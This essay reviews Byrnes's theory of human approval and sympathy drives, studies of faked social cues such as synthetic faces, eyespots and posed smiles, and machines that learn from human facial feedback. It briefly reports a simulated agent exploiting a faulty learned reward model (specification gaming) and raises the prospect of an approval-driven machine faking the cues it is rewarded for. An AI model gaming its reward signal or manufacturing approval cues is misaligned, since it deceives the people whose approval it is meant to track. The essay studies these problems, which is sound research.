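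This calculation doesn't register what the other person is pleased about, but Byrnes argues that the timing of the reflex is enough, without an extra component in the brain. The November 2025 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the fullest argument, which he later shortened because he thought he had overcomplicated a simple point. Someone who makes eye contact with you is almost certainly thinking about you, at least for a moment, whereas someone whose footsteps you hear may not know you exist. Byrnes believes that the brainstem has an innate detector for eye contact, and that it triggers the reflex strongly. The brain therefore tends to check whether somebody is pleased at the moments when that person is thinking about you.

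Through learning, a concept that is active just before a reward becomes attractive in itself. If a girl gets most of these rewards while her mother is looking at her, the thought "she is pleased with me" will predict them better than the thought "she is pleased", and the girl will come to want the former.

The argument doesn't depend entirely on detecting gaze. Someone who turns to face you, calls your name or taps your shoulder also gets your attention while thinking about you. A blind child could therefore learn to want approval in the same way, through voice and touch. This makes the model less vulnerable to doubts about innate gaze detection.

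However, a father who smiles at his daughter because his team has won would give her the same reward as one who smiles because he is proud of her. The circuit does not detect why he is smiling, so she has to learn that later. It could help that some of his smiles regularly follow her actions. If he usually smiles just after she makes her toy ring, the reward will make ringing the toy attractive, and she may gradually learn which of her actions please him.

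Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you:

| | Other person is thinking about you | Other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want friends to like you and think well of you | Sympathy Reward: you want friends to be happy |
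| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with enemies | Schadenfreude Reward: you want enemies to suffer |

Approval Reward is thus a name for what the circuit does in one kind of situation, not a separate instinct. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame, pursue status and follow the norms of those they look up to.

If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, people with a lot of one should perhaps have a lot of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that they often don't. He explains this by differences in what triggers the reflex. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely notices people in the background would mostly learn to want approval. He thinks many autistic people react to people at the edge of their vision but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, which leaves their wish for approval weak compared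 with their sympathy.

This prediction is useful because it concerns approval specifically, so autistic people's reports that they want company don't refute it. To test it, researchers would have to measure compassion and the wish for approval separately and compare both with how people react to eye contact. Byrnes also guesses that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

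### Reward with nobody in sight

When a girl reads in a letter that her aunt is proud of her, learned predictors supply the signals that her innate detectors can't. One predictor has learned which thoughts tend to accompany the social attention reflex, so a vivid thought of her aunt can trigger the reflex. The word "proud" activates a concept she has learned to associate with pleasure, and the interoceptive concept finder turns this into a signal. Because her aunt counts as a friend and matters to her, the thought produces a real reward.

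Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that ordinary learning alone wouldn't make the thought of approval pleasant for long. The girl might at first enjoy thinking about her aunt's smiles because she has enjoyed the smiles themselves, but that pleasure would fade. He imagines an animal whose brain punishes it for seeing a spider but not for knowing that one is nearby. At first the animal would dislike both situations because they are similar. But it would gradually discover that merely knowing about the spider brings no punishment, and it would learn to feel better by closing its eyes. To keep the animal worried, its brain has to generalise before it calculates the reward, so that knowing about the spider is punished too. Similarly, the thought of approval has to bring some reward of its own if the wish for approval is to survive long periods alone.

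The girl's face and voice detectors give no signal while she reads. If the update rule counted this as 0, each letter would weaken the connection between thinking of her aunt and the reflex. Byrnes proposes a "defer-to-predictor mode", in which the predictor's output itself sets off the innate reaction. The reaction then matches the prediction, so the difference in the brackets is 0 and the connection stays the same. He compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A predictor that only ever confirmed itself would never correct a mistake, so real encounters have to override it from time to time.

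A reader objected that if thoughts can bring reward, people should spend all day telling themselves that everyone is happy with them. Byrnes replied that people can't believe things at will, because what they see and remember limits what they can think, though he accepts that they sometimes manage it indirectly through wishful thinking. Elsewhere he suggests that most people imagine how they look to others, perhaps thousands of times a day, and get a faint version of the reward each time. He thinks this is part of what people call pride. If he is right, imagined approval is common but too weak to replace real approval.

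### Agents that internalise a caregiver's reward

Nobody has built Byrnes's whole circuit, but in *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) used a simulation to test one part of the idea. They asked how, after a caregiver has gone, a learner can keep up the behaviour the caregiver used to reward.

The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square in random places. It had up to 20 steps per round. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 points for reaching the green square. The agent learned the task with a standard reinforcement learning method. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the agent's success rate soon fell to zero. We would expect this of a good learner, because moving now only lost it points.

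A second kind of agent also trained an internal model of the caregiver's rewards. While the caregiver was present, the agent stored the rewards it received, and a neural network learned to predict them from the situation and the action. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced her rewards. This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal model also helped agents learn in new settings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their internal rewards did better than agents that had stopped learning. They did not differ reliably from agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though with only ten runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The internal rewards probably helped because recognising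 a good outcome is easier than planning a route to it, so the internal model worked on the new grids before the agent's habits did.

In another version, a second player could reach the goal only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached it. Only agents with an internal model kept helping after the caregiver left.

The quality of the internal model mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the goal less often. It had found loops that the faulty model scored highly, which is an example of specification gaming.

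These results support Byrnes's claim that a wish for approval needs a continuing source of reward, and that a learned predictor can provide one. But the simulation leaves out the problem his model is meant to solve, which is how to work out from a face or a voice whether someone is pleased. The agent received the caregiver's approval as a number already labelled as a reward. It also got its internal rewards only when the caregiver was away, whereas people can imagine approval even when others are present.

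Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a natural caregiver might praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, which would teach the agent that moving boulders is good in itself. To avoid this, a learner has to work out whether somebody approves of an action for its own sake or for what it leads to, and a reward signal alone doesn't provide that information.

### Starting from simpler cues

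Such a system may need even less innate knowledge than Byrnes supposes. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman described a computer model that learned to find hands and follow gaze in videos without any labels. It started with a built-in detector for a simple pattern of motion, in which something moves up to a stationary object and the object then moves or changes. The thing that moves first is usually a hand, so the model learned from these events what hands look like. People tend to look at what they are about to pick up, so the model also used the events to work out where a person was probably looking, and from that it learned how faces look when the gaze is in different directions.

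This makes it plausible that infants learn to follow gaze from a cue that has nothing to do with eyes. The model is less relevant to eye contact, because it learned where people look when they handle objects, not whether they are looking at the learner. Newborns also prefer direct gaze within days of birth, before they have had much time to learn from watching hands.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence and the brain, proposes a more general version called proxy matching. Evolution supplies a crude detector that roughly tracks something important, such as the presence of a parent. The brain then searches its learned concepts for the one whose activity best matches the detector's, and attaches the innate motivation to that concept. Once the brain has found a good match, the learned concept can take over from the detector, as when a gosling follows its mother after learning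 what she looks like.

Proxy matching and Byrnes's predictors both use correlation to find an unlabelled concept. In proxy matching, the learned concept then takes over from the innate detector, so a crude detector does little harm, but nothing is left to correct a bad match. In Byrnes's model, innate signals keep training the predictors throughout life, which makes mistakes easier to correct but means that whatever fools the detectors can also mistrain the predictors.

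### How much has to be innate

Cannell also thinks Byrnes treats too many social reactions as innate. He accepts that anger and empathy have innate circuits, though he thinks empathy relies heavily on a learned theory of mind. He attributes much of the rest to a general drive to understand and control the world. On this view, children seek status because it gives them influence, guilt is regret combined with empathy, and revenge is what people plan when angry. Cannell suspects that innate detectors of people mattered more to our smaller-brained ancestors than they do to us.

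Byrnes replies that people seek revenge because they crave it, sometimes at the cost of everything else they want, and not because they have calculated that it will benefit them. He adds that sociopaths, autistic people and others differ enormously in their social drives, yet people in all these groups can be good at achieving difficult goals. If social drives came from a general drive for control, it would be odd for them to vary so independently of competence.

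The point about revenge is weak, since Cannell already accepts that anger is innate. The point about variation is better, but Cannell could attribute some of the differences to empathy, which he also counts as partly innate. The disagreement about approval is over whether it needs its own reward. A child might want approval simply because pleased adults are more helpful, and the experiments on infants' vocalising don't rule this out.

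Byrnes's later work is somewhat closer to Cannell's view. He had already said that a few innate reactions might explain the most important social behaviour, and in his current model, compassion, spite and the wish for approval all come from one circuit. But he still thinks the brain has separate circuits for play, loneliness, love and several other things.

### Circuits nobody has found

The model is specific enough to be proved wrong, but researchers have not yet located most of its parts. Byrnes puts the visual detectors in or near the superior colliculus. He is "just guessing" that the social attention reflex is in the hypothalamus. He lists several candidate sites for the interoceptive concept finder, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the insula, but says he really doesn't know which is right. He thinks the friend-or-enemy setting probably consists of two groups of cells in the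 hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do, but nobody has identified them.

He proposes to find the reflex by starting from an innate detector, such as the one for faces, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination. A preprint from April 2026, *A collicular–hypothalamic pathway for social visual awareness*, reports something similar in mice. The researchers showed videos of other mice to females that had never had pups. The videos activated cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin, and the females began to retrieve stray pups sooner than females that had watched other videos. Silencing the oxytocin cells during the videos removed this effect. The team also recorded from cells in the superior colliculus that connect to the same part of the hypothalamus, and these cells responded strongly and persistently to the videos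 of mice.

This is encouraging for Byrnes, because it links a visual area he considers innate to a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. The mice also chose to watch other mice when they could have watched something else, so the sight may have been rewarding. But the mice had presumably lived with other mice, so they may have learned the response. The experiment also didn't test whether the pathway turns attention away from an animal's own feelings, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's reflex.

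### What else the predictors might learn

Even if the circuits exist, they might learn the wrong things. One critic told Byrnes that a predictor should connect an innate reaction with everything in mind at the time. By that reasoning, a spider landing on an exercise bike in a dark basement should make the bike's owner afraid of exercise bikes, which doesn't happen.

Byrnes first replied that attention moves around about ten times a second, so people think mainly about the spider when the learning happens. The critic pointed out that somebody who sees a spider on a bike is also attending to the bike. Byrnes then accepted that the owner does become nervous about exercise bikes, though he thinks too slightly to notice. The effect would grow if spiders kept jumping out of different bikes and fade after many uneventful encounters.

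This is a reasonable reply, and it applies to approval too. A child may briefly associate her mother's delight with a yellow cup on the table. But the cup will often be there when her mother isn't delighted, so the association will weaken. The same process won't remove an association with something that nearly always accompanies approval, such as a particular tone of voice, even if the tone is only incidental.

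A harder problem is that the concepts themselves may change. A predictor learns that a certain pattern of activity in the cortex means "happy", but the cortex keeps learning, and years later the same pattern might mean something else. The predictor can follow the change as long as innate signals keep correcting it. Another reader suggested that someone who saw no human face for many months might lose the connection between other people's pain and her own.

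Byrnes answered that his theory makes no firm prediction about this, because nobody knows how quickly concepts drift. He thinks they drift very little after early childhood, since adults can still understand memories from decades earlier. That is good evidence against wholesale change but weaker evidence against small shifts, which might change how strongly a person reacts to a memory even if they still understand it.

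If the model is right, isolation should affect its parts differently. A person alone still feels pleasure and pain, and these would keep correcting the predictor that learns what "happy" means. The predictor for the social attention reflex would get no corrections, because she would meet nobody to set off her detectors. She should therefore still understand well what it is to be pleased, but might react less reliably to the thought of other people.

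Geese may offer an easier test, because their attachment begins with a crude cue. In a discussion under *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a comment that appears to be by Byrnes raises two possibilities, which it describes as casual speculation. A goose's trained predictor might gradually go "off the rails" and respond to meaningless patterns, or the imprinting mechanism might switch off in adolescence, leaving the goose to stay with other geese because they are familiar. If the second possibility is right, evolution doesn't rely on one early detector to maintain an attachment for life, and a human wish for approval may likewise need fresh corrections from real people.

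## How easily the cues are faked for people

Meeting other people keeps a learned sense of approval accurate only if the cues they give are genuine. A photograph, a polite smile or a machine that answers promptly may set off the same detectors as a person who is really pleased.

A fake can trigger a quick reaction, such as turning to look or smiling back, and can also change what someone believes or does. Someone might jump at a coat hanging in a dark hall as if it were a person, then realize a second later that it is not. In Byrnes's model, even a fake that convinces nobody could mistrain the predictors.

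### Faces in objects and faces from computers

People often see faces in objects such as power sockets, which psychologists call face pareidolia. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, found that the brain represents these illusory faces in face-selective parts of visual cortex. Their representation relative to human faces and ordinary objects changed markedly over time, which would fit a first impression that the brain then revises. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, note that earlier studies mostly found similar responses to faces and face-like objects, but consider it unclear how far the two share a neural basis.

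In an experiment with eight monkeys, reported in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, face-selective cells responded more to pictures containing an illusory face than to matched pictures without one. They still responded more to the first set after the researchers removed the face-like arrangement, and people's ratings of how face-like a picture looked did not explain the cells' activity. So the patterns that activate these cells differ somewhat from those that make a person see a face.

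Illusory faces trigger a reaction but hardly ever change what people believe, since someone who sees a face in a socket knows that it is a socket. Computer-generated faces can also change what people believe. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, in which 315 people sorted 128 faces into real and synthetic. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) recounts that the participants were right 48.2% of the time, no better than guessing, and that another group rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

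Image generators have changed since then, and more recent results vary widely. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) showed each face for less than three seconds. Sulimani and colleagues cropped out the hair and removed the colour. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a large web experiment with portraits made in July 2025, found the highest accuracy. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen for their difficulty. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) showed a real and a synthetic face side by side and asked which was not real. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every row of this table.

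| Study | Source of synthetic faces | People tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 65% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos website | 54 | 65% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85% |
| Pavão | Midjourney | 165 | 54% |
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | 119 without training or exceptional face-recognition skills | 42% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of pictures. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) required a separate rating study to find synthetic faces that people reliably recognise as artificial, because realism varies so much from one picture to the next. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the pictures as much as on the people judging them. A faker can also keep only the most convincing results, as Pavão did.

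In another task, Gray and colleagues showed one face at a time. Untrained people of ordinary ability caught only about 30% of the synthetic faces, and they were more likely to answer "not real" when the face was real than when it was synthetic. Sulimani and colleagues found that people rated synthetic faces more attractive than real ones, 4.6 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The real faces came from a research database whose models may not have been chosen for their looks, but a fake face can evidently please people more than a real one.

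These experiments probably overestimate how often people notice fakes in ordinary life. Ivory and colleagues note that their participants tended to answer "real" even though they had been told to expect artificial faces. There also seems to be no way of looking that reliably exposes a fake, since *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, found no stable gaze pattern that marks out synthetic content. Videos may be harder to fake, since in *Is this real?* people did better than an algorithm at spotting manipulated videos, but not manipulated still images.

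As a sign of approval, however, a genuine photograph is no better than a synthetic one, since nobody is there in either case.

### Eyes on the wall

Pictures of eyes can test whether a fake cue changes behaviour without changing belief. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous partner. When the computer displayed stylised eyespots, almost twice as many participants gave something. The eyespots were not very realistic and did not make participants any less anonymous. Nettle (2013) takes the result as a sign that people have automatic mechanisms for detecting gaze, and that cues can activate them even if they barely resemble real observers.

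*Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) tested whether a picture of eyes would make people pay more into an honesty box. The box was in a university coffee room, where 48 people could use it to pay for drinks. The researchers put a picture above the price list, alternating each week between eyes and flowers. People paid an average of 42 pence per litre of milk used in the weeks with eyes, 2.76 times as much as the 15 pence they paid in the weeks with flowers. None reported noticing the purpose of the pictures.

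This striking result comes from only ten weekly totals in one room. Later evidence suggests the true effect is much smaller and may be absent in many settings. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, ran two meta-analyses of earlier experiments and found no evidence that fake eyes make people more generous. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, gives the effect sizes as 0.03 for the amount people gave, across 26 experiments, and 0.13 for whether they gave anything, across 27.

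A larger analysis by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, did find an effect. It combined 216 results from 91 articles, covering generosity and other kinds of behaviour. The average effect was 0.117 standard deviations on how much people did something, and a log odds ratio of 0.231 on whether they did it at all. If 40% of people would give without the eyes, a log odds ratio of that size would raise the figure to about 46%.

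Individual experiments have also failed to find the effect. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, 355 people played the dictator game, and neither pictures of eyes nor making their choices public led them to give more. The second result makes the first weaker evidence about eyes, because pictures of eyes would be unlikely to work where a real audience did not. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes earlier research in which even three dots arranged as a face made people more generous, but its own experiment found no such effect on charitable donations.

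In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle replies that most of the failures come from laboratory games, in which participants know that an experimenter is watching and many give generously anyway. He says he knows of no direct replication of the coffee-room study, successful or not. He also cites positive results from field studies of other behaviour, including one on donations in a Japanese tavern and one on a campaign against dog fouling.

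Nettle is right that a laboratory game is a poor test of what people do when they think they are alone. But his explanation would lead one to expect different results from different types of experiment, and Wang and her co-workers found no significant difference. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers*, also found no effect in a field study, although it may not have met all of Nettle's conditions. They suggest that pictures of eyes may have worked in earlier experiments by hinting at what the experimenter wanted.

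Eyes may be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and reported that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. If that result holds up, it fits a fear of being caught better than a wish for approval. It is easy to make something that people detect as a pair of eyes, but much harder to change their behaviour with it.

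### Posed smiles

Almost anyone can lift the corners of their mouth on purpose. A smile that also narrows the eyes, called a Duchenne smile, has a reputation as a sign of real enjoyment. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* traces this reputation to Frank and Ekman's estimate that only about 20% of people can control the eye muscle at will.

Later research found that Duchenne smiles are much easier to produce than this implies. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* cites several studies in which people produced them on request and others in which people showed them in unpleasant circumstances.

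In *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*, 32 people watched recordings of their own smiles, 272 in all, and classified each one as posed or spontaneous. One trained observer saw the eye movement that defines a Duchenne smile in 95% of the spontaneous smiles and 36% of the posed ones, and a second observer saw it in 92% and 60%. If half of all smiles were posed, 73% of the Duchenne smiles identified by the first observer would be spontaneous, and 61% of those identified by the second. The movement is therefore only weak evidence of pleasure.

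The observers agreed poorly about which smiles were posed. Their agreement scored 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it dropped to 0.13 when the researchers included the smilers' own classifications. Even three of the smilers found it hard to tell which of their smiles were posed. Some said that a posed smile became real when they noticed how absurd it was to smile at the picture.

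Untrained observers are also bad at telling posed smiles from genuine ones. According to *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*, they are right about 55% of the time in some studies and closer to 70% in others. These figures are for considered judgements, not first reactions. People generally see those who smile as happier, more likeable and more honest, so a posed smile that passes as genuine presumably brings many of the same benefits.

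A posed smile can be sincere. A father who is proud of his daughter may smile on purpose to make sure she notices. An observer who dismissed every posed smile would therefore miss some genuine approval.

### Deliberate laughter

People can also laugh on purpose. In *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter*, Kamiloğlu, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) note that deliberate and spontaneous laughs differ both in how people produce them and in how they sound. Researchers usually propose that partly separate brain pathways control the two. If so, deliberate laughter should be hard to perfect, because people cannot fully control the pathway that produces spontaneous laughter.

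*Laughter and culture* summarises the broadest test of whether listeners can tell real laughs from fake ones. Gregory Bryant and colleagues played 36 laughs, half of them spontaneous, to 884 listeners in 21 societies. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% across the societies, so listeners everywhere did better than chance but still made many mistakes.

Listeners tended to judge a laugh as real if it was higher in pitch and varied more in loudness, both of which go with excitement. An actor who can imitate excitement should therefore be more convincing. Listeners in small-scale societies were slightly more likely than others to answer "fake", so they caught more of the deliberate laughs but recognised fewer of the spontaneous ones.

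Listeners can also learn something accurate from a fake laugh. Kamiloğlu and her co-workers played laughs to 273 Dutch and 131 Japanese listeners, who could to some extent tell whether the person laughing came from their own culture. They did this equally well with spontaneous and deliberate laughs. Neither this experiment nor Bryant's shows whether a deliberate laugh lifts a listener's mood before she has judged it, as a quick reaction would.

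### Machines that respond

A robot or an on-screen character can look back, smile and answer at the right moment, which a poster of eyes cannot do. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, a paper about a human-like android, describes an experiment in which the more often a robot looked at people's faces, the more often they looked back. In another experiment, a robot's positive expressions attracted more attention than its negative ones.

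People may react even to eye contact that doesn't involve them. In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, observers watched a person make eye contact with another person or with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Eye contact between the person and the robot increased activity in the observers' smiling muscles and reduced it in their frowning muscles, compared with scenes without eye contact. Eye contact between two people had no such effect. The researchers suggest that a look between two silent people is ambiguous, while one between a person and a robot seems simple and friendly. They came up with that explanation after seeing the result, but the observers clearly did not need to mistake the robot for a person to react.

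*Perceptive Recommendation Robot* describes a study in which a robot in a shop talked about products to 95 pairs of customers. The customer nearest the robot looked at it for an average of 0.91 seconds when there was no shared attention, 1.89 seconds when it was weak and 2.65 seconds when it was strong. Some customers may have looked only because the sudden voice surprised them. An experimenter chose the robot's remarks by remote control, so the customers were responding to a person's sense of timing.

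These experiments measure looking and muscle activity. They don't show that anyone believes a robot is pleased with them, or works to please it.

A talking avatar adds a voice, which is even easier to fake than a face. In a study by Ivory and colleagues, participants could tell cloned voices from real ones only 54% of the time. But an avatar has to keep its face, voice and timing consistent throughout a conversation, and fooling people with separate photographs and recordings doesn't show that it can do this convincingly.

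Responsive machines differ from other fakes because one of the cues they provide is real. If a robot smiles whenever somebody speaks to it, its smile does depend on what that person does. A detector of contingency that fires in response is working correctly, but it is a mistake to infer from this that somebody is present and pleased.

### Why the same detector can be right or wrong

How far a learner can trust a detector depends on how common fakes are, as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose that a detector fires on 90% of the occasions when somebody really approves (its hit rate) and on 5% of the occasions when nobody does (its false-alarm rate). The numbers are invented. If *p* is the share of occasions that are genuine, the share of detections that are right is:

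0.9 × *p* ÷ (0.9 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 1,000 occasions.

| | 20% of occasions genuine | 1% of occasions genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine occasions | 200 | 10 |
| Correct detections | 180 | 9 |
| Other occasions | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49.5 |
| Share of detections that are right | 180 ÷ 220 = 82% | 9 ÷ 58.5 = 15% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but most of its detections in the second are wrong, only because there are so many more chances for a false alarm. A baby may smile at a mask, but this weakness rarely misleads her if nearly all the smiling faces around her belong to people who are fond of her. If she were surrounded by screens full of smiling faces, her situation would be closer to the second column.

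The example assumes that fakes are accidental. Someone who designs a fake to set off the detector also raises the false-alarm rate. If that rate rose from 5% to 50%, only 31% of detections would be right, even with 20% of occasions genuine.

### What protects people in practice

People can reduce false alarms by requiring several cues to agree. A learner could add a second detector with the same error rates as the first and accept only when both fire. If the detectors' errors are independent, about 77% of acceptances are right even when just 1% of occasions are genuine, but the learner recognises 81% of genuine approval instead of 90%. The benefit depends on that independence. A portrait that happens to look friendly usually won't also speak, whereas an avatar's designer can supply the face, smile and voice together.

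Remembering individuals also helps, because people can then judge how often each person's smile is genuine. A girl can learn that her aunt smiles only when she means it, while the man in the phone shop smiles at everybody. But recognising a face is not enough. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that synthetic pictures can pass for photographs even when viewers know the face. The girl's protection is that she knows how her aunt behaves and can ask her about it later.

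People can correct some of the remaining mistakes by seeing what follows the cues. Someone who approves of a person tends to help her, seek her company or speak well of her, and someone who is pretending is less likely to. Even young children can give more weight to what follows an expression than to the expression itself, as the three-year-olds did when they learned to look at a frowning woman because a cartoon followed. But consequences can take months to appear, and a skilled flatterer may provide some of the same help, company or praise.

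With experience, people also learn to discount cues that often mislead them. Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of training in the flaws of synthetic faces. Trained people with ordinary face-recognition skills caught 51% of the fakes, compared with 31% for a similar group without training. But the trained group still did no better than chance overall, because they also called many real faces fake. Kim and Kim found that accuracy was correlated with having seen more AI-generated content, and they expect the useful clues to change as generators improve.

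Discounting the cues therefore makes people miss some genuine approval, just as the listeners who caught more fake laughs also missed more real ones. Someone who learns to distrust every smile will rarely fall for flattery, but she will also overlook people who like her. All this assumes that the learner benefits from noticing a fake, which may not be true of an agent that fakes the cues for itself.

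Discounting a fake cue also probably changes people's judgements more than their first reactions. People still see a face in an electrical socket even though they know it is a socket. If a smile is somewhat rewarding before people judge whether it is sincere, they could still enjoy a machine's smile while knowing that nobody is pleased with them.

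## Whether such cues would keep an artificial approval drive honest

A machine with an approval drive would need a way to tell when people are pleased with it. Engineers have let machines learn from human expressions since at least 2007. Their results show how well a machine can read approval when it can get a smile only by pleasing somebody. A machine with other ways to get a smile might behave very differently, and researchers have argued about that since the early 2000s.

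### Machines that have learned from faces

In 2007 Joost Broekens had a simulated robot learn a navigation task while a person watched. Software converted the watcher's expression into a number, positive for a pleased face and negative for a displeased one, and the robot added this number to the ordinary reward from its task. It learned significantly faster than a robot without a watcher. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) point out that Broekens put nine stickers on the face to help the software and fixed the value of each expression in advance. Broekens (2011) still considered how to tell whether a user's behavior is feedback at all an unsolved problem.

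In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a simulated gripper learned from experience what a user's facial expressions meant. Its task was to choose the grip that the user wanted for each object. Its only reward signal was a button the user could press, which subtracted five points and sent the gripper back to the start. A webcam tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the gripper learned which arrangements of these points tended to come before a button press. When every object was new, the user pressed the button about 137 times over 15 rounds, compared with about 624 times for a gripper that was given the object and its current grip but no information about the user's face.

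The comparison favors the gripper that watched the user's face, because the other gripper could not carry anything it learned from one new object to the next. Even so, the other gripper did better when there were only two grips to choose from. All the results also come from a single trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. But the design has an advantage over Broekens's. His robot treated the smile itself as a reward, so a misread smile taught it the wrong thing. The gripper's reward was a button press, and it used the face only to help predict that reward, so further presses could correct a misreading.

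*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. Webcams recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches, and software measured how amused, contented, sad or focused they looked compared with their usual expression. One network learned to predict these reactions, and a second learned to adjust the sketches to get better reactions. In a blind test, new viewers preferred the adjusted sketches to the originals 62% of the time (2,843 to 1,770). The program had apparently learned that people smile at cats with large, smiling faces.

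The researchers also noticed that people smiled at the mere idea of a computer making drawings, or at their own face on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. The training evidently worked despite these errors, probably because they were spread over good and bad sketches alike. The program also could make people smile only by drawing something.

The study by Li and colleagues shows how much errors in reading faces can impair learning. They asked 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum to train a video-game character by pressing keys for good and bad behaviour, and filmed their faces. A network predicted from two seconds of film whether each keypress had been positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time when nobody had mentioned faces, and 78% when the researchers had told people that the character would learn from their expressions and made them compete. The researchers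 then simulated the training with these predictions in place of the keypresses. At accuracies of 66% to 73%, the character learned only slightly better than from random feedback. At 78% it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every prediction was right.

Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the network only had to classify faces at moments when the person had pressed a key, and never had to distinguish smiles that were feedback from smiles that weren't.

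Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did not ask people to perform their reactions. Participants watched a cartoon bus earn 6 points for picking up a passenger and lose 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid them in proportion to the bus's score to give them a reason to care, but told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A network learned to guess from face and head movements which event had just happened. In a live test with ten new people, the bus used these guesses to work out what to collect and what to avoid. It scored better than a randomly moving bus in nine sessions, and in seven the estimate of the rewards it finally favoured was one that would lead to the best behaviour.

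Beating random movement is a weak test, but the task is hard even for people. Six of the researchers tried to infer the objects' values from the same films, and only one did reliably better than chance. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They also warn that people who know a machine is learning from their faces may put on expressions to steer it.

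The most direct attempt to give a machine something like innate cues is *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022). It lists simple facial expressions, emotion in the voice, touch and interaction as things that humans are born to respond to, and builds a reward for robots from all of these except touch. The evidence that infants learn to recognise smiles casts doubt on part of this list, but a designer can hardwire a smile detector even if evolution did not. With unfamiliar people, the face component identified the right emotion 69% of the time and the voice components about a third of the time. On 437 short video clips, the reward correlated moderately with people's judgements of how good it would be for a robot to have caused the scene.

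No robot in the study learned from this reward. The reward also measures only whether somebody seems happy, not what the person is happy about. The designers left out touch partly because some robots might have a shape that invites touching, which would inflate their scores.

More recent projects differ mainly in what they measure. Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023), in *FERGI*, measured the movements of individual facial muscles while people looked at computer-generated images. Adding these measurements to existing programs improved their predictions of which images people preferred. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals instead of faces. A simulated robot arm that learned from these signals did significantly better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one that received a detailed reward for each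 step. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) uses facial expressions to inform a language-model tutor through its prompt, not as a reward.

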